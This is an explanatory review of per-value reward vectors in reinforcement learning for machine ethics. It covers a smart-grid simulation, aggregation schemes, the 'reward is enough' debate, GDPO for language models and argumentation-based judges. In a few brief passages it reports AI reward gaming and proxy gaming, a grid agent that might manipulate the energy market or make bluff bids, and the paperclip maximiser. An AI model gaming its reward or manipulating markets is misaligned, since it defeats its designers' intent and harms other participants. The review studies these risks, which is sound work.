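# Separate ethical feedback for each moral value in reinforcement learning, and when the agent should consult a human

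## The agent, its reward and the moral values it is judged on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Nobody shows the agent the right action, but it learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward over time. Anyone who wants the agent to behave ethically can therefore build ethical judgement into the reward by making it high for conduct they approve of and low for conduct they don't.

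A reward given as a single number doesn't show how well an agent did on each moral value. Suppose an agent manages electricity for a household, and keeps the inhabitants warm while leaving the neighbours short of power. A reward of 0.5 might stand for that, or for a middling result on both counts. Per-value feedback is a reward made of several numbers, one for each moral value. A moral value here is anything by which people judge the agent's conduct, such as equity or well-being. The difficulty is then deciding what to do when the numbers conflict, and when the agent should stop and ask a person.

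### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes its situation (the "state" in textbooks), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that a policy can be as simple as a lookup table or involve an explicit search.

An agent receives its reward immediately, but the consequences of its action often come later. A building that buys electricity at noon pays for it then and gets the benefit in the evening, when its inhabitants come home. The agent therefore needs to estimate the long-run reward of taking an action a in a situation s. This estimate is called the Q-value and is written Q(s, a). "Value" here means a number, not a moral value. To avoid confusing the two, the French computer scientist Rémy Chaput calls Q-values "interests"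 in his doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022). His doctoral work provides the fullest example of separate feedback for each moral value.

The classic way to learn Q-values is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and after every step it corrects one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

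Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best Q-value in the new situation is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate in the cell moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, to 2.17.

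Over many repetitions the estimates settle, provided the agent tries every action often enough. It therefore has to balance exploiting (taking the action with the highest Q-value so far) against exploring (trying others in case they are better). An agent that only exploits can get stuck on the first passable action it finds, while one that only explores never uses what it has learned.

A table can also be too large to be practical. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) gives chess as a case with far too many situations for a table, and describes the usual remedy, a neural network that estimates the Q-values. Chaput's agents keep the table, and their algorithm sorts continuous measurements into a limited number of typical situations and does the same for actions. One reason for keeping the table, according to *Learning to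 identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023), is that its Q-values can be inspected, and an agent has to compare Q-values to notice that moral values conflict.

### From one number to several

With per-value feedback, the reward becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a)), where m is the number of values and each component measures how well action a in situation s accords with one value. Such a problem is called a multi-objective Markov decision process. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the rest of the model stays the same: the situations, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation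 to the next, and the discount factor.

The Q-value also becomes a list, with one estimate per moral value for every action in every situation. The agent updates each estimate from the matching component of the reward. Both the update above and the choice of the next action take a maximum, which always exists for a set of single numbers. A set of lists may not have a largest member, so there may be no best action.

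Chaput (2025), in *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines*, a talk given in French, shows the problem with three actions and four moral values. The first action has Q-values (3, 4, 3.5, 3), the second (1, 2, 3.5, 3) and the third (5, 3, 2.5, 3). The first action is better than the second on two moral values and equal on the other two, so there is no reason to take the second. The first action is said to Pareto-dominate the second because it is at least as good on every moral value and better on at least one. Neither the first nor the third action dominates the other, since the third is better on the first moral value but worse on the next two. These two actions make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

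Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, apply the same test to whole policies by comparing the expected long-run reward of each policy on every objective. Chaput's thesis applies it to the actions available in one situation, which are the options a person chooses from when the agent asks for help.

Dominance rules out poor options but does not rank those left on the Pareto front. Choosing a single action requires someone to set priorities, most simply through a weighted sum, which multiplies the score for each moral value by a weight and adds the results. The weights are at least zero and conventionally add up to one. Any rule that turns several numbers into one is a scalarisation, and a weighted sum is a linear scalarisation. With equal weights, Chaput's first and third actions both score 3.375. With a weight of 0.4 on the first value and 0.2 on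 each of the other three, the third action scores 3.7 and the first 3.3.

Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose objectives are speed, cost saving and comfort. These are ordinary goals, but the same arithmetic applies to moral values. The passenger is short of money, is in no hurry and has recurrent back pain, so the weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort. The car is approaching a speed bump and can brake or accelerate.

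| | Speed (weight 0.1) | Cost saving (weight 0.5) | Comfort (weight 0.4) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 |

The car should brake. Neither action dominates the other, since accelerating is much better for speed, so the choice depends on the passenger's weights. If cost and comfort kept their ratio of five to four, accelerating would become the better choice once the weight on speed passed about 0.24. This threshold is low because speed earns a reward of 5 while no other component goes above 2.1, so the weights are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards they multiply.

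Once the weights are known and fixed, the car can collapse each reward vector it receives into a single number and learn in the ordinary way. Deschamps and colleagues point out that this does not work when nobody fully knows the user's priorities in advance, or when a weighted sum cannot express them. They also show that some policies on the Pareto front are not optimal under any weights.

### The smart grid

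Most of the evidence on per-value feedback with a human in the loop comes from one simulation, which Chaput built with advice from Ubiant, an energy-technology company. It models a smart grid as a small neighbourhood that shares a local source of electricity, such as a hydroelectric plant, and is connected to the national grid. Each building also has solar panels and a battery, and one agent acts for each building.

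Chapter 3 of the thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, describes three kinds of building, with hourly energy needs taken from a public dataset for Anchorage, Alaska. A household has a 500 watt-hour battery and can move up to 2,500 watt-hours in one action. An office has a 2,500 watt-hour battery and can move up to 14,100 watt-hours, and a school has a 10,000 watt-hour battery and can move up to 205,000.

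An action consists of six quantities of energy, all set at once:

- how much to consume from the local plant
- how much to consume from the building's own battery
- how much to store in the battery from the local plant
- how much to give back to the local plant from the battery
- how much to buy from the national grid
- how much to sell to it

Before acting, each agent observes eleven numbers. Three are hidden from its neighbours: the charge in the battery, the inhabitants' comfort at the previous step, and the running balance of money earned and spent on energy. The other eight are common to all the agents: the hour, the energy available locally, how equally comfort is spread across buildings, the energy wasted, the energy consumed beyond what the local plant had, how far the neighbourhood has managed without the national grid, the median comfort, and the share of buildings whose comfort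 is below half that median.

Four moral values supply the rewards. The thesis and the 2023 paper use different names for two of them.

| Moral value (2023 paper) | Name in the thesis | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Security of supply | It is moral to improve the comfort of one's own building |
| Affordability | Affordability | It is immoral to make the building pay too much |
| Equity | Inclusiveness | It is moral to make comfort more equal across buildings |
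| Environmental sustainability | Environmental sustainability | It is moral to avoid buying from or selling to the national grid |

The moral value "well-being" concerns the agent's own building, but the simulator also uses the name for one of its shared observations, the median comfort of everybody. The rule for environmental sustainability is a proxy, because it counts trade with the national grid and not emissions. Read literally, it means that selling surplus solar power counts against a building.

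The moral values can conflict in ordinary situations. EthicsAI's *The SmartGrid use-case*, the simulator's documentation, describes an hour when the local plant cannot meet everyone's needs. If a building consumes all it wants, another may go short, which reduces equity. Buying from the national grid instead is worse for environmental sustainability and perhaps for affordability. The building can also consume less, but then its own inhabitants are less comfortable. Chaput calls a situation a dilemma when no available action is good enough on every moral value by the user's own standards.

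Researchers in this area have often tested machines on trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Chaput, drawing on Travis LaCroix, objects that philosophers devised these problems to probe the difference between killing and letting die, and that they are poorly suited to training machines. In the smart grid, most hours involve easy decisions. Even then, a building should probably not take more energy than it needs, and an agent has to learn to make these decisions as well as the hard ones.

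### Where the question comes from

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically. Vishwanath and colleagues searched for work up to the start of 2024 that pursued this through reinforcement learning, and they list thirteen papers that use several objectives and fourteen that use ordinary single-reward methods. In many of the multi-objective systems, however, ethics is added to a main task, so the reward vector separates the main task from ethics but not one moral value from another.

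*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) criticises part of this tradition. It argues that most such work has the agent maximise a nonmoral reward under ethical constraints, and that without a moral reward function there is no principled basis for calling the resulting policy ethical. In the smart grid, every component of the reward does stand for a moral value, which answers the criticism in form, but a formula for equity may not capture equity. Chaput and colleagues concede that some moral values, such as human dignity, may be impossible to specify formally, and settle for rewarding or punishing the aspects that designers can specify.

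The other line, multi-objective reinforcement learning, grew out of engineering problems that were not described in moral terms. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. The usual practice is to combine all three into one reward and adjust the numbers until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. For machine ethics, *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping the rewards separate, as a vector, because this makes trade-offs between moral values explicit.

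Chaput developed separate rewards in stages. In the first part of the thesis, Chaput trains agents on a single reward. The second part introduces judging agents, programs that each assess conduct against one moral value, but merges their judgements into one number for simplicity. As Chaput explains in Chapter 6, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, merging discarded the judges' information about conflicts, so the third part passes each judgement to the learning agent separately.

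Separate feedback for each moral value may not be workable, because the agent has to learn several estimates for every action and has no single best action to aim for while it learns them. A second question is how this feedback changes the way the agent consults humans, and whether the agent can pick out the conflicts that need a person, present them intelligibly, and reuse the answers so that it does not have to ask every hour. A third question is who sets the priorities among the values. Some designers set them before training begins, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* discusses a system whose values have a fixed order from the start. Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not make such decisions when the stakes are high, and would leave those about the reservoir to a body such as a government. In a smart grid, each inhabitant, the neighbourhood or the system's designer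 could decide, and they may well disagree. Chaput took the moral values used in the thesis from the literature on energy policy, and acknowledges that nobody consulted users or stakeholders about them.

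## What is lost and gained by adding the values into one number

Before anyone sets priorities among the moral values, the designer has to decide whether to give the agent a separate score for each value or a single combined reward. Combining the scores makes learning simpler but discards information that the agent cannot recover.

### Different conduct, same reward

Any practical rule for combining scores gives the same reward to some very different results. Chaput calls these cases collisions in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*. If the rule averages the scores, an action that scores 0.5 on each of two moral values earns the same reward as one that scores 1 and 0. If the rule takes the lowest score, an action that scores 0.2 on both values earns the same reward as one that scores 0.2 and 0.8.

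Averaging the scores for each moral value can hide a trade-off. For example, [0.5, 0.5] and [1, 0] have the same average, but neither dominates the other, and people could reasonably prefer either. If the agent is rewarded for the minimum score instead, it earns nothing extra for moving from [0.2, 0.2] to [0.2, 0.8], even though this is better on one moral value and no worse on the other. A weighted sum rewards any such improvement as long as every weight is above zero.

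Collisions carry over from rewards to Q-values, which the agent uses to choose actions. Chaput imagines an agent that has learned a Q-value of 0.5 for each of three actions. They look equally good, so the agent might as well choose at random. With a separate Q-value for each moral value, the same actions might turn out to be [0.5, 0.5], [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Someone then has to decide whether to respect both moral values moderately or one of them fully at the other's expense. An agent with aggregated Q-values makes this decision at random, and its estimates don't show that the actions differ. Chaput adds that the right choice can differ between users, and between summer and winter for the same user, depending on how well they tolerate heat or cold and on the cost of heating.

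Even when the moral values are kept separate, different conduct can produce the same Q-values. A Q-value is an average over many possible futures, so an estimate of [0.5, 0.5] can mean that every run scores [0.5, 0.5], or that half the runs score [1, 0] and half score [0, 1]. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company that must not neglect either of its two large clients. A truck earns [1, 0] for a delivery to client A and [0, 1] for a delivery to client B. If it picks one client at random at the start of each run and serves only that one, both clients do equally well on average, but in every run one of them gets nothing. Anyone who uses separate Q-values to judge the agent's conduct therefore needs to know whether they care about the average or about each run.

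### An option that no weights select

A weighted sum can also fail to select a balanced option, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent has three options, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on equity and well-being. None dominates another. The table gives their totals under three sets of weights and two other rules.

| Option | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lowest score | Sum of square roots |
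|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.26 |

The balanced option scores 0.4 whatever the weights are. Two weights that add up to one cannot both be below 0.5, so one of the extreme options always scores at least 0.5 and the agent never chooses the balanced one. If an engineer slowly shifts the weights from equity to well-being, the agent's behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other at the halfway point. Such a jump is a practical sign that the weighted sum is excluding a compromise. If the balanced option scored 0.6 on both values instead, the agent would choose it for any weight on equity between 0.4 and 0.6.

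*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) places such options in concave regions of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards. How much this matters depends on whether the agent may choose between options at random. Tossing a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both values, so the agent does not need the compromise if only averages matter. But the coin-tossing agent completely fails one moral value every time it acts, as the truck fails one client on every run. Deschamps and colleagues note that random policies can be ethically questionable in fields such as medicine, which need strong guarantees.

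Both of the other rules in the table select the compromise. Taking square roots before adding makes each further gain on a moral value count for less, so an agent does better by raising its weakest score. These rules still produce a single number, but Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* that a non-linear rule has to be applied to the totals the agent accumulates, not to the reward at each step. In the delivery truck example, each delivery earns [1, 0] or [0, 1]. The lowest score is 0 in both cases, so a truck that received only the minimum at each step would never earn anything and would have nothing to learn from. One delivery to each client gives a total of [1, 1], with a minimum of 1. Applying the rule to the totals therefore requires keeping a separate total for each value until then.

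### Priorities that change, and people who need reasons

Vamplew and colleagues also object to aggregation because it requires engineers to fix the trade-offs before training. Most engineers are neither ethicists nor lawyers, do not decide what the system is for, and may not be responsible for its use. Vamplew and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect anyone to get the rewards right on the first attempt, and they expect priorities to change during a long deployment. An agent that has learned only from a weighted total has no separate estimates to use when the weights change. An agent that has kept separate estimates and learned policies for a range of priorities can switch policy without retraining, but learning for many priorities at once has its own drawbacks.

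Vamplew and colleagues also argue that keeping the values separate helps an agent explain its actions. If an agent with one reward is asked why it bought electricity from the national grid, it can report what it observed and that the action maximised its reward. With a separate estimate for each value, it can report how much environmental sustainability it gave up and for what, and which action it would have taken under other priorities. They propose a cycle of oversight that builds on this. The agent learns a set of policies, someone selects one that suits the current priorities, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the priorities, the policies or the list of objectives.

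They also think separate objectives could help an agent decide when to defer to a person. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage to products and lost production. It could ask a person or shut down safely, unless the parrot is flying straight into the production line and there is no time for either. Separate estimates for each objective are not enough, since the agent also needs a measure of its own uncertainty. A designer could instead attach a separate conflict detector to an agent with a single reward.

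The weights in the self-driving car example were hard to interpret because the rewards differed in size, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* raises the same problem for moral values, which usually have no common scale. If the affordability score counts cents instead of euros, it becomes a hundred times larger and outweighs the other scores, although nobody's priorities have changed. The paper also warns that combining several moral considerations into one reward encourages proxy gaming, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Separate scores make gaming easier to notice but do not prevent it, because an agent can game a bad equity formula just as easily when equity is scored separately.

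### The case for a single number

An agent that receives a separate score for each moral value still has to choose one action, and a designer who knew which action that was could write a single reward to produce it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives such a reward, which is +1 when the agent takes the desired action and −1 when it takes any other. A reward of this kind can produce any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. This is of little practical help, since a designer who already knew the right action in every situation would not need a learning agent.

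A more useful argument applies to cases like the self-driving car, where a weighted sum with known and fixed weights expresses the priorities correctly. Separate signals then add nothing to the best policy:

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₘJₘ(π)

Here Jᵢ(π) is the expected long-run reward of policy π on moral value i, wᵢ is the weight of that moral value, and J(π) is the expected long-run reward when the agent receives only the weighted sum at each step. The two sides are equal because adding over moral values and then over time steps gives the same total as adding in the opposite order. Both methods therefore rank all policies identically, but the agent with a single reward uses one Q-value per action instead of m.

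The weights in a single reward can vary with the circumstances. If a household says before training that it cares more about comfort in winter and more about cost in summer, the reward can use different weights for each season. Changing priorities are therefore a reason for separate signals only when nobody can specify the changes beforehand.

An agent that computes a list of scores and then applies a fixed rule to them behaves exactly like an agent whose single objective is the output of that rule, so the label "multi-objective" does not mark a difference in behaviour. The separate scores are useful because a person can read them before the agent applies the rule, and can change the rule afterwards. If nobody will ever do either, and the rule is a weighted sum, the designer may as well add the scores into one number from the start.

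Separate signals also have drawbacks, because somebody has to supply feedback on every moral value and learning gets harder as the number of values grows. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues report that most existing multi-objective methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most of the research uses two to four. The smart grid, with four moral values, is within that range, but a system built on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten.

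A designer who adds the values into one number can still record the separate scores without training on them. This takes almost no extra work if the scores already exist. An auditor can then find collisions by looking for actions with nearly equal totals but very different components, though recording the scores doesn't help the agent notice them.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The best-known defence of a single reward is about intelligence and hardly mentions ethics. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss,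 and learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without a separate reward for any of them. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and expect solutions to the general problem to cover it.

*Scalar reward is not enough* replies directly to *Reward is enough*, but the two papers disagree on fewer points than their titles suggest. They disagree about where abilities come from. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but deny that it accounts for social intelligence or the full human use of language. They point out that animals have many drives, and that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. Neither paper reports an experiment that would settle this, and the answer would make little difference to someone building an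 agent for a smart grid.

They also disagree about which problem is the general one. Vamplew and colleagues treat a single reward as a vector with one component, so methods for vectors cover both cases. Silver and colleagues could answer that once somebody has chosen a rule for combining the components, there is again one quantity to maximise. Each side is right about a different stage of the work, because the vector can be reduced to one number only after someone has chosen a rule.

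Silver and colleagues write that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and Vamplew and colleagues agree. Silver and colleagues do not discuss safety, so the papers do not conflict there either. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, and that might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this alarmingly close to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all available resources, and enslaves humanity, to make paperclips. They also give the example of a smart grid agent that is trained to keep a household comfortable and its costs low, and that might learn to manipulate the energy market or submit bluff bids.

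These dangers are a better reason to include more moral values than to keep them separate. A single reward with a large penalty for bluffing would discourage it more than a vector with no component for honesty. Keeping values separate helps with conflicts among those already included, and it makes a missing one easier to add later.

### What a single reward can express

Silver and colleagues go beyond weighted sums and say that a single reward can also represent different attitudes to risk. Whether that is true depends on what the reward may take into account. Many formal results concern Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks for which no Markovian reward can express what is wanted, and gave efficient algorithms that check whether a given task has such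 a reward and construct it if so. One of their counterexamples has two situations and two actions, and the agent may use either action in either situation, but not the same action in both.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, took up the case of several objectives. They asked when a single Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a given rule for trading the objectives off. Their theorem is that this happens only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward therefore cannot express any of these aims:

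- maximising the lowest score
- putting one objective strictly ahead of another
- meeting as many minimum scores as possible
- maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum

The last two resemble the acceptance thresholds that Chaput's users set, so the result bears directly on the smart grid.

The theorem does not contradict the recipe of rewarding the desired action, because Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. Their reason is that an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so training has to push it in the right direction from wherever it is. Someone who cares only about the best policy can dismiss part of the theorem, but the delivery truck is a problem even then. Its best action depends on which client it served last, whereas an agent with a Markovian reward can always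 do as well as possible with a policy that ignores the past.

Silver and colleagues allow non-Markovian rewards, since their definition lets the environment respond to the whole history. In the truck example, the reward can therefore be how much the lower of the two clients' totals has just risen, which is 0 for a first delivery to client A and 1 for a delivery to client B after it. Over a run, these rewards add up to the lower total. The agent now receives a single number and serves both clients, but whoever computes the reward has to keep a separate tally for each client, which the agent doesn't receive.

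Even a reward that depends on the whole history has limits. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which maximising a single reward can express a set of preferences. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
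- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than one between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markovian reward, they add a fifth, about how preferences carry over when the same step comes before two different futures.

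Ordinary moral rules break some of these conditions. Suppose equity always comes before comfort, and let A be good only on equity, B only on comfort, and C on neither. A gamble between A and C is better than B if it gives any chance of A. If it gives no chance of A, it is just C, which is worse than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

A minimum requirement can break independence. For example, a neighbourhood may want as much comfort as possible, provided that equity averages at least 0. Plan A scores 1 on comfort and 0 on equity, and plan B scores 3 and −1. Plan A is better because plan B falls below the minimum. Mixing each plan equally with plan C, which scores 0 on comfort and 2 on equity, reverses the preference. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on comfort and 1 on equity, and the mixture with B averages 1.5 and 0.5. Both meet the minimum, so the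 mixture with B is better because it provides more comfort. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a goal with a constraint may have no equivalent single reward. A neighbourhood that sets a minimum for equity is unlikely to be persuaded if defenders of single rewards reply that its preferences are irrational and ought to change.

Completeness is the condition that matters most for consulting people. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that it rules out goals whose parts cannot be compared, and some philosophers believe happiness and justice cannot be. A single reward can show that two options are equally good, but not that someone has no view on which is better. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers should know what they give up by using a single reward and be open to other ways of describing goals, but not that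 they should abandon single rewards.

Two options can be incomparable even if the agent must eventually act. Choosing one does not establish that it was better, let alone establish a ranking of every possible pair. Pareto dominance leaves incomparable pairs unranked, so an agent with separate scores can wait for a person to choose between them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether ethical guidance must end up as a single reward, and suggests that if it must, the fault may lie in reinforcement learning itself rather than in particular designs.

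### Evidence from language models

Developers of language models often train on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and brevity. They therefore run into collisions, where different reward profiles add up to the same total. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls a weighted sum the dominant workaround and says its faults include sensitivity to scale and interference between conflicting preferences. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same collision that Chaput does, in which equal weights make the reward profiles [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0] indistinguishable. It proposes adjusting how the rewards combine throughout training, based on which ones lag behind, fluctuate or have recently improved.

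The most detailed experiments are in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA. It examines a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals, a measure of their spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

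Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now satisfies both rewards. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) compares the answers on each reward separately, then adds the results, so the better answer gets an advantage of 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. A final step rescales the advantages across the training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

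GDPO preserves more distinctions than GRPO, but it still adds its separate results together, so different combinations can produce the same total. Liu and colleagues discuss three answers, two of which satisfy only the first reward, while the third satisfies only the second. Each answer's rewards total 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO's separate results for the three answers are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. Liu and colleagues present this as a difference that GDPO preserves, but with equal weights each answer's two results cancel, and the sum is zero again.

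When GDPO scores [1, 0] and [0, 1] differently, it gives the higher score to the answer that satisfies the reward fewer answers in the group satisfy. With four answers scoring [1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0], the one answer that satisfies the first reward gets 0.63 before the final rescaling, and the two that satisfy the second get 0.37 each. In effect, GDPO is a weighted sum whose weights depend on how much the answers in a group differ on each reward. How rarely an agent respects a moral value does not indicate how much that value matters, though this weighting may still be a sensible way to train a model.

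In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Correct: before training | Correct: GRPO | Correct: GDPO | Too long: before training | Too long: GRPO | Too long: GDPO |
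|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO gave fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four, so the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is slightly overstated. On a separate test of calling software tools correctly, GDPO raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

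The same experiments show how poorly weights can convey priorities. Brevity is easier to learn than mathematics, and under both methods the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers changed little, and they saw a clear effect only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. An easy reward that reaches its maximum early while a harder one declines is a warning sign for moral values too, since a value whose reward is easy to earn could crowd out the others whatever weights people had agreed on.

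Work outside NVIDIA partly supports these findings. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that adding up rewards before comparing answers discards information about trade-offs, and that comparing answers on each reward separately does not in general discard it. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applied GDPO to an image generator with two rewards, one for pleasing people and one for following the prompt. Training on either reward alone made the model worse on the other. GDPO improved both, and it improved prompt-following more than training on that reward alone did.

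*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons with training logs, reports the opposite result. None of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline with a single reward that counted secondary aims only once the answer was correct. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the other rewards diluted the signal for correctness. Another variant crashed or became unstable, a third ran out of memory after about 213 steps without learning anything, and the last had learned nothing after about 250 steps. Some of these look like engineering failures, and brief logs are weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues' repeated runs. But the explanation about dilution is plausible, since GDPO puts every reward on the same scale before applying the weights. This helps when the rewards matter equally, but does harm when one of them should dominate and the weights don't reflect that.

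## Getting a separate feedback signal for each value

To learn a separate Q-value for each moral value, an agent needs a reward for each moral value after every action. These rewards can come from hand-written rules, a language model, or people who compare pieces of behaviour. The source determines what a score such as 0.3 on equity means and whether anyone can find out why it isn't higher.

### Judges built from arguments

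*AJAR* (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning), by Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023), builds rewards from arguments. Each judging agent covers one moral value and holds a graph of arguments about what the learning agent has just done. Some arguments count in favour of the conduct, some count against it, and neutral ones only serve to defeat others. An arrow, or "attack", from one argument to another means that the second no longer counts if the first stands. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an example for environmental sustainability, in which "high gas emissions" counts against the agent, but the neutral argument "not often activated" can defeat it.

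Chapter 5 of Chaput's thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, supplies most of the arguments for a small equity graph. One argument, that the building gave energy away, counts in its favour. Three others, that it consumed 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average, count against it. A neutral argument, that the building stored a lot of energy at the previous step, attacks the argument in favour. This prevents a building from getting credit for hoarding energy and then giving it away. Another neutral argument, that the building had been short of energy for several steps, attacks all three arguments against it.

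Suppose a building consumes 27% more than the average and gives some energy away. The judgement has three steps:

1. The judge removes every argument that is untrue at the moment. The building did not consume 30% more than the average, so that argument goes.
2. The judge settles the attacks. It accepts each argument that nothing attacks, removes whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. An argument survives if accepted arguments have removed all its attackers. The surviving set, the "grounded extension", is always unique.
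3. The judge divides the number of surviving arguments in favour by the number of surviving arguments in favour or against. If there are none of either kind, the reward is 0.5.

| What else is true of the building | Surviving in favour | Surviving against | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| It stored a lot at the previous step | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It had been short of energy for several steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |

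The formula in step 3 is easy to understand but crude. Three arguments in favour and none against already give a reward of 1, so the agent gets no extra reward for a fourth. The chapter compares five formulas. One of them starts at 0.5, moves up by an equal step for each surviving argument in favour and down for each one against, and reaches 1 or 0 only when all the arguments on one side survive and none on the other. In the first row of the table, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.33 for the same conduct and the same graph.

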